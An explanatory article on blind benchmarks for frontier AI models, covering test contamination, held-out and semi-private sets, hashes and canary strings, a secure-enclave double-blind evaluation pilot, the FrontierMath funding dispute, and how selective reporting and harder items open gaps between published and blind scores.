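# Blind research benchmarks for frontier AI models and what low scores on unseen problems tell forecasters

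## What a blind benchmark is and how its scores are read

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of grade-school math problems that mirrors GSM8k, a widely used public test for language models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that accuracy for models in the Phi and Mistral families was up to 13% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k.

A blind benchmark is a test whose items the developer of the tested model cannot see until the tester has collected the answers, as was the case with GSM1k. A published score is the result that a developer or a public leaderboard reports on openly available items. The score gap is the published score minus the blind score for the same model on the same kind of task. Such gaps are common but not universal. *GIM* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine several cognitive domains, and 47 model configurations had nearly the same ability estimates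 on its public and private parts (the correlation was about 0.97).

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. The rule usually depends on an answer key, meaning the reference answers or grading instructions that a person or program uses to check each response.

Frontier models are the most capable systems from the leading AI companies, and outsiders can mostly use them only through those companies' own services. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), an analysis of 34 models, traces frontier scores mainly to the companies' model cards, technical reports and blog posts. Independent checks arrive weeks to months after a release, according to the paper.

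A language model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and its training cutoff is the date when collection of that text stops. Contamination is the presence of test items, answers or close copies in the model's training data, or in anything the model can look up during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one of whom had the answer key beforehand. An examiner cannot tell from the marks alone which student had the key, and detecting contamination in AI models is harder still because outsiders generally cannot inspect the training data.

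A harness is the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools, checks its work and may call it many times, and it can greatly affect the score. When First Proof (2026), a project that examines AI systems on unpublished mathematics, put ten problems directly to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model answered seven correctly for $36, while a harness built on the same model answered nine for $1,888. The harness is one part of elicitation, the whole effort to get a model's best performance, which also includes prompts, tools and computing budget. A percentage next to a model's name leaves all of this out. Angulo and colleagues audited evaluation documents and found an elicitation budget in only 13% of them. Their coders often disagreed, so the figure is rough, but the omission is clearly common.

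A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Two Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a materials science test, but their scores differ by 18.7 points on the harder problems in *FrontierMat* (2026).

### What makes an item unseen

The simplest safeguard is the held-out set, the part of a benchmark that its makers keep private for scoring. This keeps the questions off the web, and so out of the training data that developers gather there. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to the safeguard each one gets past, and holding out the test prevents only one of them. Their example is a private clinical genomics test whose makers wrote the questions from published case reports. The questions are secret, but ordinary web crawls contain the reports, so a model can recall the association between gene and disease when the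 makers hoped it would reason.

A benchmark can be secret from some AI companies but not others. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred expert-level problems, is private apart from twelve examples. But OpenAI funded it and has access to a subset of the problems and solutions, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues noted in *First Proof* (2026), so that subset is a blind test only for other companies' models. Keeping the answer key secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes.

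A post-cutoff item is a question whose answer first became public after the model's training data ended. RealMath draws such questions from newly posted papers in mathematics and computer science. ArxivRollBench, the benchmark in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), takes six months of recent papers across eight fields and turns fragments of them into exercises, such as putting passages in order or filling a gap. The model could not have learned these answers in training, provided the developer's stated cutoff is accurate and the answers were really new.

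But a new question may follow an old template. Angulo and colleagues point to models that score highly on newly written word problems and then often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Since the answer is public by the day of the test, a model with web access may also find it online. The protection ends once a developer trains a model with a later training cutoff.

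A benchmark can use problems that somebody has solved but not yet published, so that a model cannot find the answers on the web. Abouzaid and colleagues argued for questions that arose in a mathematician's own research, with proofs that had never appeared online, in talks or in any public forum. A tester can then let the model search freely, as a working researcher could. A human solution also shows that the problem can be solved and gives some idea of how hard it is.

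A blind problem can still have a close relative in the literature. In a later round of the same project, three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that its contributor had already published for a similar case (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Suitable problems are also scarce, because a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year, and none can be used in a blind test after publication. These tests are therefore short, and on a ten-problem test a single lucky or unlucky problem moves the score by ten percentage points.

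The last kind of unseen item is a problem that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to leak. An old paper may turn out to contain a solution, but in that case the problem was wrongly listed as unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 open conjectures. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them under the fixed protocol, which allowed one attempt per conjecture, and five in total when the testers also counted additional attempts, some with larger budgets and different configurations.

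A score of two out of 68 means settling two conjectures that mathematicians had not. Nobody knows how many of the other 66 a strong human could settle with the same effort, or whether some are out of anyone's reach, so there is no human score or known maximum to compare the result with. There is also no answer key, so someone has to check each claimed proof from scratch.

A held-out question with a numerical answer is easy to grade but also easy to compromise. Open conjectures are nearly impossible to compromise, but forecasters can learn little from a model's failure on one because no human has solved it either.

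### Two meanings of "double-blind"

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it described as the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Double-blind here means that Google could not see the test questions and the testers could not see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a company guards as its main asset. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a tester queries a proprietary model through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer receives the questions in plain text. To prevent this, the pilot put both the questions and the weights inside encrypted hardware and released only the aggregate results. *TRUCE* (2024) had already described the difficulty of keeping test and weights private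 at the same time.

The other meaning of "blind" comes from academic journals and concerns the grading. For the second First Proof examination, the organizers gave each machine-written solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system had produced it. The referees knew that all the solutions were machine-written, so the procedure guards against a preference for one company's system over another's but not against a general prejudice for or against AI.

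Hiding the questions from a model's developer and hiding the model's identity from the graders are separate arrangements, and "double-blind testing" and "double-blind grading" would be clearer names for them. The First Proof organizers disguised the solutions after the test, but the systems called public models over their developers' interfaces, so the problems passed through the developers' servers. Similarly, hiding the questions from Google does not hide the model's identity from whoever scores the responses. A benchmark can be blind without either arrangement, as long as the developer has not seen the items beforehand.

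### Three things that "research ability" can mean

Much confusion about low scores comes from treating research as one skill. It helps to separate three levels.

At the lowest level, a model answers a closed, research-level question. The question may take a specialist days, but somebody has already posed it, and it has a definite answer in a known form. FrontierMath's answers, for example, are integers or symbolic expressions that a program can check. Frontier models now do well on such questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. On the corrected part of each benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered more than 90% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. Counting the best of four is generous, and the average over single attempts is a better guide to reliability.

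Proving a stated result is a different task, because the model has to produce an argument that holds at every step, and at present a human expert usually has to read it. Abouzaid and colleagues call this the final and most well-specified stage of mathematical research, since the question and the framework for answering it are already in place. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman could prove only because Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change. A test of proofs would measure only Perelman's step.

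The third level is choosing and carrying out an open-ended project. A researcher has to pick hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them, and recognize when an approach has failed and start over. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents (models that act over many steps with tools) the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and six days for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors clearly rejected both results. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write a total of 135 follow-up papers on research directions that scientists at US national laboratories had not published. None of the papers met all of the scientists' conditions.

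Even these tests only partly reach the third level. Humans supplied the question or the direction in both, so they mostly measure how well a system carries out research rather than how well it chooses what to study. The organizers of First Proof wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

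A model can do well at one level and poorly at another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90% in physics but failed in much the same way as the other agents when Kirgis and colleagues reran one of their two projects with it. A score gap compares seen and unseen tasks of the same kind, so the term doesn't apply to these two results, which come from different kinds of task. The poor project result does not suggest that the physics score was inflated, and there was little reason to expect success on the project from a high score in physics.

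### How forecasters use the scores

Capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when, from measurements of what they do now. A common method is to plot the scores of successive models against time, extend the line, and read off the date when it crosses a threshold. The forecaster must then argue that the threshold corresponds to a real-world capability, such as completing a research project unaided. The stakes are high because, as Kirgis and colleagues observe, many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI agents will soon do AI research themselves. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release and that contamination affects widely used tests. They recommend tracking performance on privately held benchmarks,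 the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them, without treating any one of these signals as decisive.

Low blind scores are usually cited as evidence that the published trend overstates what models can do. But a low score on unseen problems may reflect a limit of the model, inflation in the published scores it is compared with, or faults in the test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The rejected machine-learning papers seem to reflect a limit of the models, though the sample is only two. The drop on GSM1k points to inflated published scores. The physics audit found faults in a benchmark with a reported average of 32.29%, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged over 87% on the questions that the auditors retained. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so they are not directly comparable, but faults in the test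 probably account for a good part of the difference. A forecaster who mistakes such faults for a limit of the model will put the date of capable AI research too late, and one who overlooks inflated published scores may put it too early.

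## How test items are kept from model developers

Before a test question reaches a model, someone writes it, reviewers check it, and a funder pays for the work. A tester then sends it to the model, which usually runs on computers that its developer operates. The question can leak at any of these steps, and a safeguard at one step does little to prevent leaks at the others.

### Where an item can leak

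People who write test questions know the answers, and some also advise AI companies. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the safety benchmark AILuminate, had its suppliers write prompts under strict non-disclosure terms and did not share the prompts broadly with its own working groups, according to Trask and colleagues. Cruz and Aji would bar anyone who writes a problem for a test from entering a model in it. They borrow the rule from the international science olympiads, where problem authors may not train students.

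Reviewers also need to see the questions, and their checks can cause a leak. Benchmark makers often try draft questions on current models and discard the ones the models answer correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, a large test of expert-level questions, used this method. It makes the test harder, but it also sends the questions to the developers' servers before the benchmark is finished.

Funders may want access to test items in return for their money. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, accepts donations from AI companies but gives donors no access to its unpublished tasks. Its testing policy also requires staff and board members with a personal interest in a company to stay out of decisions about testing that company's models.

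Most private benchmarks are most exposed during the test itself, when the questions reach the company that developed the model. The usual safeguard is a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the company promises not to store them. Not every company will sign one for every model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic attached a 30-day retention policy to Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model to avoid exposing its private tasks. Anthropic had said that it would not train new models on the stored traffic, so the remaining risk was an accident or a broken promise. ARC Prize's decision protected its tasks but left the public without an independent score.

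Published examples leak less, but they show developers what to practice on. OpenAI used 75% of ARC-AGI's public training tasks to train the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested. The public tasks are meant for training, but using them this way meant that the private tasks were new to the model only in their details. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) therefore recommends the stricter rule that no test item may closely resemble any training example.

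A model that can search the web during a test may find the answer online, and its search queries may leak the question. ARC Prize turns web search off to prevent such leaks. Testers who want to see how a model would work with a researcher's normal tools have to accept this risk or use each question only once.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize publishes some tasks for anyone to study or train on. It withholds two other sets, which for ARC-AGI-2 have 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

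ARC Prize tests commercial models on its semi-private set, which it introduced along with a public leaderboard (*Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*). Testing these models means sending the tasks to their developers' servers, so ARC Prize requires zero-data-retention agreements, but it acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. The fully private set is the best protected because only a few trusted parties can access it, but ARC Prize uses it for its own competition, not to score the leading commercial models.

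ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. A model may do better on the public tasks because developers can practice on them. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have been exposed too, whereas in most such comparisons the warning sign is a large gap. The gap also narrows when a model can solve nearly everything in both sets, so the check is of little use on a test close to saturation.

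The sets may also differ in difficulty, so the interpretation of a gap between their scores depends on the benchmark version. ARC-AGI-1's public tasks are easier than its semi-private ones, and ARC Prize accepts a community result as consistent if the two scores are within 10 percentage points. ARC-AGI-2's sets are much closer in difficulty, so the allowance is only 3 points. For ARC-AGI-3 the allowance is 15 points, but the public tasks are harder, so an uncontaminated model should score higher on the unseen tasks. A leak of those tasks would widen the gap instead of narrowing it.

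### Hashes, encryption and marker strings

When a test is secret, the tester could change the questions or the answer key after seeing the results. Publishing a hash of the test file beforehand guards against this. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always produces the same string, and in practice nobody can construct a different file that produces it.

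Cruz and Aji suggest that organizers put the questions and scoring code into an encrypted archive and publish its hash before the test. After the test, they release the archive and its key. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the organizers did not alter the archive. This check cannot show that the test stayed secret or that its answers are right.

Publishing a hash of the answer alone can reveal the answer. If the answer is a whole number below a million, an outsider can hash every candidate and see which one matches. Organizers can prevent this by encrypting the whole archive before hashing it, or by adding a long random string to the answer before hashing. They can also publish the encrypted answers and release the key later, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues did in the first round of First Proof.

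A benchmark's makers can put a long random string, often called a canary, into every file to make copies easier to find. Developers who want to avoid contamination can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. The string can also serve as evidence of contamination, because a model that can reproduce it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks from 2022, carries such a string.

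A model's failure to recite a benchmark's canary string doesn't show that it wasn't trained on the questions. Someone who copies a question into a forum post will probably omit the string, and a model may learn a document's contents without being able to recite a random string from it. A model that can recite the string may have learned it from a web page about the benchmark rather than from the questions. Filtering out documents that contain the string also depends entirely on the developer's cooperation.

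### One attempt and fresh questions

Scores leak information about a test even if its questions stay secret. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests them all on 100 secret questions. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of five percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 27 will score about 60% on average, and the developer can publish that score without having seen any of the questions.

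The number 27 comes from a real case. Trask and colleagues recount a finding by Singh and colleagues that one company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and then published the top scorer. Real variants would differ in quality and share many of their errors, so the example shows how the selection works but can't be used to estimate how much the company gained.

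The remedy is to score each entry once. In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize used the semi-private tasks for the live leaderboard and scored entries on the private tasks only once, after the contest closed. Teams had to publish their solutions before they received their official private scores, so no team could hide its entry after seeing a disappointing result.

For commercial models, ARC Prize tells developers not to treat its tests as a development tool. It reports only one run per configuration, with a cost limit of $10,000 per run. This reduces the expense and how often ARC Prize sends the tasks outside the organization, but some of the difference between two models' scores may be due to chance.

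Even careful testers eventually have to replace their questions. ARC Prize releases a new version of ARC-AGI roughly once a year. Sarma and colleagues also recommend faster methods, including benchmarks with new questions every month and programs that generate questions during the test. They want organizations outside the leading AI companies to maintain the held-out sets.

Replacing test questions makes trends harder for forecasters to track, because the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games rather than grid puzzles, so its scores do not continue the trend line from ARC-AGI-2. Testers could keep some old questions in each new edition to make scores comparable, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked. A reserve of unused questions from the same batch is better, if the makers are able to write more than they need at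 the start.

### The enclave pilot

With a zero-retention agreement, the tester has to trust the company to keep its promise. The pilot that Isaac and colleagues announced on August 27, 2026 tried to replace part of this trust with hardware. Google DeepMind worked with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and OpenMined, a nonprofit whose PySyft software managed the exchange.

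A secure enclave is hardware that encrypts everything in working memory with a temporary key that never leaves its chips, so the company that operates the machine cannot read the data, even by inspecting the memory directly. Trask and colleagues describe how a model's owner and a tester can share one. Either party can start the enclave, which gives that party the power to switch it off but no other privilege. The owner loads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester loads the prompts and the evaluation code. They can exchange mock versions beforehand to check that everything works together. The enclave runs the code only after both parties approve it, and they choose in advance who receives the results.

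Remote attestation lets each party check what software is running on a machine it cannot look inside before loading anything onto it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before that layer takes control, and the chip signs all the hashes. Each party supplies a random number that must appear in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. Each party then compares the hashes with the values it expects and releases its data only if they all match.

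A match proves that a genuine chip is running exactly the expected software, but not that the software is safe. A program that secretly copied the prompts to Google could also produce a matching hash. Someone therefore has to read the code, but an AI company may regard it as a trade secret. The proposed solution is to let the company black out parts of the code while a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, which cannot send data out of the enclave.

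The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini depended on proprietary code that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact version in use and confirm its hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

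That last limitation is serious because an enclave is supposed to protect its users from a dishonest cloud provider, and here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. The tester still had to trust Google, though less than if it had sent the prompts over the ordinary interface. The arrangement would make an accidental leak into training data, probably the more common danger, much less likely.

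AVERI and the Singapore institute both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed before. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the model's responses either. In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses.

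The pilot tested the method, and Trask and colleagues report no scores, so forecasters cannot use it to judge whether Gemini does worse on unseen questions. The prompts also concerned safety rather than research ability. The model fitted on a single graphics processor, but the largest models would need many connected machines, and nobody in the project has yet shown that the arrangement works at that scale.

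It was still a clear advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked anything if it failed. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. If they are right, tests of this kind could become routine once companies agree on standard contracts and code.

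### Who owned FrontierMath

Technical protection does little if a model's developer already has the questions. Epoch AI, an AI research organization, published FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, far above any earlier result. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support around the same time in a revised version of its paper. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known which company was funding their work.

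In January 2025, after public criticism, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

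Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath at all to guide o3's development, and had downloaded the problems for evaluation only long after it finalized the model's training data.

Both accounts may well be accurate. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders could not check, and a verbal promise was weak protection for a result that attracted so much attention. Even without training on the questions, a company that knows what a test contains can improve its score by collecting similar material or by choosing among versions of a model according to their scores on the test. McAleese also denied that OpenAI had done these things, but outsiders again had only his word.

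Epoch then set aside 50 problems and withheld their solutions from OpenAI, which still received the problem statements. A company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. For Tier 4, a harder set that followed in 2025, Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems. Those problems are a proper blind test of OpenAI's models as long as Epoch does not expose them during testing.

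The episode is a good reason to check who owns a private benchmark before treating its scores as blind. A funder's identity and access rights should be public before the first results are published, while contributors can still decide whether to take part.

### Sealed examinations and outside checks

In March 2026 Cruz and Aji proposed an "LLM Olympiad" that would combine several of these safeguards in one event. Organizers would first publish the rules, including computing limits and the answer format, but would keep the types of task secret. Existing competitions often announce the task in advance and hide only the test data, which lets teams build a system for that one task. A team that does not know whether to expect logical reasoning or extracting facts from reports has to enter a generally capable model.

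Teams would submit their models before anyone outside a small committee had seen the problems. The organizers would run every entry with the same harness, publish the results, and release the tasks and code two to four weeks later. If they found a scoring error during the test, they would have to disclose it and rerun all the entries. A first event would have 5 to 10 tasks, each with 100 to 500 questions.

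The freeze is fully reliable only for models whose weights the organizers can run themselves. A company that offers its model only through its own servers would promise not to change it during the test. The organizers could repeat a few questions to see whether the answers shift, but they could not detect whether the company secretly sent questions to a different model or gave its model extra tools. Cruz and Aji would therefore report these results separately, as weaker evidence. This is a considerable limitation for forecasting, because most of the leading models would be in this group.

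Critics of closed tests have a more basic complaint, which Cruz and Aji share. If outsiders cannot see the questions, they cannot find ambiguous wording or wrong answers, or work out why one model did better than another. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of errors on the original GSM8k, but after Vendrow and colleagues cleaned it up, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. Researchers could discover this because GSM8k was public. FrontierMath also contained many errors, but outsiders had little chance of finding them in problems they could not read.

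Under the Olympiad's approach, the questions have to stay secret only until the test is over. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in them and search the web for close copies that the organizers missed. This seems right for a single examination, but each round needs new questions, and good ones are expensive, especially at research level. People may also act on the scores before anyone finds a mistake. For models on company servers, the organizers might release only summary logs, so outsiders could check the questions but not every response.

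The results of a small exam also depend heavily on which tasks its committee chooses. With five tasks, replacing one could reorder the models. Cruz and Aji suggest an open call for tasks and a separate score for each task, which would at least make the problem visible. They have not yet run an Olympiad, so their proposal is untested.

ARC Prize never releases its semi-private tasks when it publishes a normal result. It publishes its testing code and the models' outputs on the public tasks, and an independent panel of academics reviews its methods, though not each result. Outsiders can check most of the procedure, but they have to trust ARC Prize about the tasks that determine the score.

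Some tests cannot follow the Olympiad's example. Scale AI and a US government center recently introduced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about knowledge that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale kept the data private so that models could not have seen it, and reported that the best models were about 67% accurate. Publishing every question and answer afterwards would let outsiders check that figure, but could also give the dangerous material to anyone who wanted it. For such questions, Cruz and Aji suggest a delayed or partly redacted release. Giving a few independent experts confidential access would allow a fuller check, but everyone else would have to trust those experts as well as Scale.

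## Why a blind score can fall below a published one

Keeping the questions secret removes one possible reason for a high published score, but a blind test usually differs from the public one in other ways too. Its questions may be harder, its testers may use a different harness, and its graders may apply stricter rules. It helps to write the score gap as a sum of five parts:

score gap = contamination + selective reporting + harder items + weaker elicitation + stricter or faulty grading

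Contamination and selective reporting raise the published score. Harder items, weaker elicitation and stricter or faulty grading lower the blind score. Any of these effects may be absent, and some may be reversed. For example, a blind tester with a better harness than the developer's would shrink the gap between the two scores.

The sum is only an accounting aid, because the size of each part depends on the others. If an answer key wrongly rejects one correct answer in five, it lowers the score of a model that would otherwise get 80% by 16 points, but lowers the score of one that would otherwise get 30% by only 6. Contamination can also hide differences in difficulty, since a hard question is easy for a model that has memorized the answer. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* argues that benchmark points have no natural unit. Going from 80% to 90% may take much more progress than going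 from 30% to 40%, or much less, so a part that is twice as large is not necessarily twice as important.

### Contamination

The most direct form of contamination is memorization, where the model recalls a question and answer it saw in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of memorization on 72.5% of the questions in MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of academic subjects. A model may also learn from near copies that pose the same problem in different words. Or a developer may tune the model to a test's style, such as the kind of answer its graders prefer, without using any of the questions.

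Hiding the questions prevents memorization, but a developer can still tune a model to the test's style using published examples or an earlier edition. If the blind and public tests share that style, tuning raises both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the styles differ, the model loses the benefit on the blind test, and the gap grows even though no question leaked.

Near copies are harder to filter out. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training example as a near copy if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. They found near copies of every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and of about 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually filter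 their data by looking for shared strings of text, but no single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the near copies.

The team then trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half with no copies in the training. Training on texts that were merely similar to the questions had almost no effect. Accuracy did not rise on a different test of detective puzzles, but the model scored close to chance on that test, so this is only weak evidence that the learning did not transfer.

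Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 examples in real training data are near copies. At that rate, near copies still raised the score on the unseen half of MuSR by 10 to 11 points. But they had generated the MuSR copies themselves and found no natural ones in the data they searched. The experiment therefore shows that near copies can raise a score, but it doesn't measure how much they had raised Olmo 3's own score.

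These results mean that a small gap between the published and held-out scores doesn't prove the published score is sound. If a benchmark's makers write all the questions to one recipe and publish half of them, near copies of the public half can also raise the score on the hidden half. Both scores would then be inflated, with almost no gap between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect of tuning. They trained three versions of a small model on different proportions of data from Chatbot Arena and compared each with a reference model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The MMLU score went from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training had not made the model better in general.

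Arena's operators object that an AI judge, not human voters, decides the winners on ArenaHard. Some of the gain may also come from near-duplicate prompts, because users repeat themselves. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they collected in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Selective reporting

A simpler case shows the arithmetic behind the earlier example of picking the luckiest of 27 equally good versions. Suppose each version has a true ability of 50% but scores either 45% or 55% on any one test, depending on luck, with equal probability. With two versions, the chance that at least one scores 55% is three in four, so the better score averages 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 45 = 52.5%. With N versions, the best score averages 55 − 10 × (1/2)^N, which is 54.7% for five. On a new test, the winner's expected score is still 50%, the same as every other version's.

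On a real test, luck roughly follows a bell curve, and the best score among ten independent, equally able variants averages about 1.5 standard deviations above their expected score. Selecting the best score therefore adds more on a shorter test. For variants that average 80% correct, it adds about 4.4 percentage points on a 200-question test and 1.4 on a 2,000-question test.

Variants of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the advantage of publishing only the best variant's score. If the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the gain is half what it would be if they were uncorrelated. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

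Outsiders cannot observe this similarity, and even people with access to the models can easily measure it wrongly. In one family of Qwen models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores, the kind of figure leaderboards use to rank models. The smaller test had about 9% of the questions but produced 91% of the random variation in that average.

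In 391 of 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically reliable, even assuming no selection.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. Companies could withdraw a variant without publishing its score.

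To measure the benefit, the team entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where several members worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A 100-point lead on this scale means winning about 64% of the votes. The team also simulated the effect of testing many variants, but the paper's figures conflict. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

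Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink toward zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, and that its policy of letting any developer test unreleased models had been public since March 2024. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, distinguishes choosing a lucky variant from choosing a better one, and describes choosing a better one as part of a benchmark's purpose.

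Arena is probably right that luck fades on a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes, but on a fixed test a lucky score stays in the published table. Arena's reply is less convincing about incentives. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public responses ignored the main problem, which was that companies could enter dozens of models and publish only the winner's score. A variant that wins because voters like its style can keep its advantage as votes accumulate, but may lose it on a blind test of research questions.

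In September 2025, LMArena, as the company was then called, published a policy that still lets every developer test several variants. If a model collected votes before its release, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

A developer can also use each private score to design the next variant, which turns selection into tuning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) treats repeated queries to the same held-out set as a form of contamination, so the boundary between the parts of the gap caused by selection and by contamination is partly a matter of convention.

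Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. This suggests that developers mostly report honestly and that careless or exaggerated reporting is an unlikely cause of large gaps on that test. But Epoch AI and the developers used the same public questions, so the comparison cannot detect contamination, or a model variant that a developer chose because it happened to do well on those questions.

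### Harder items

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes only questions that leading models had failed, so this selection made initial scores on the 2,500-question test low.

Suppose a model answers the easy half of a set of draft questions correctly 90% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. The question writers test it once on each draft and keep only the questions it gets wrong, which are 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Nine in ten of the remaining questions are hard, so filtering alone lowers the same model's average to 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18%.

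When a test's questions are chosen because earlier models got them wrong, a newer model that makes different mistakes will lose less from this selection. Some of the rapid early progress on such a test may therefore arise because the questions were not selected against the newer models.

Phan and colleagues wrote that the low scores highlight a significant gap between the models and human experts. Experts wrote thousands of questions that the models failed, which supports this. But the percentage doesn't measure how wide the gap was, because Phan and colleagues had removed the questions on which the models did well. They also kept a private set to check whether developers overfit to the public questions. If both sets went through the same selection, comparing scores on them avoids this problem, unlike a comparison with an older, easier exam.

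Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also raises the share of faulty questions, because a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong answer key is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the draft questions have wrong keys and the models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. Filtering then removes four fifths of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers can catch many of the faulty questions. Humanity's Last Exam had two rounds of review, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from the exam had a wrong or physically impossible reference answer.

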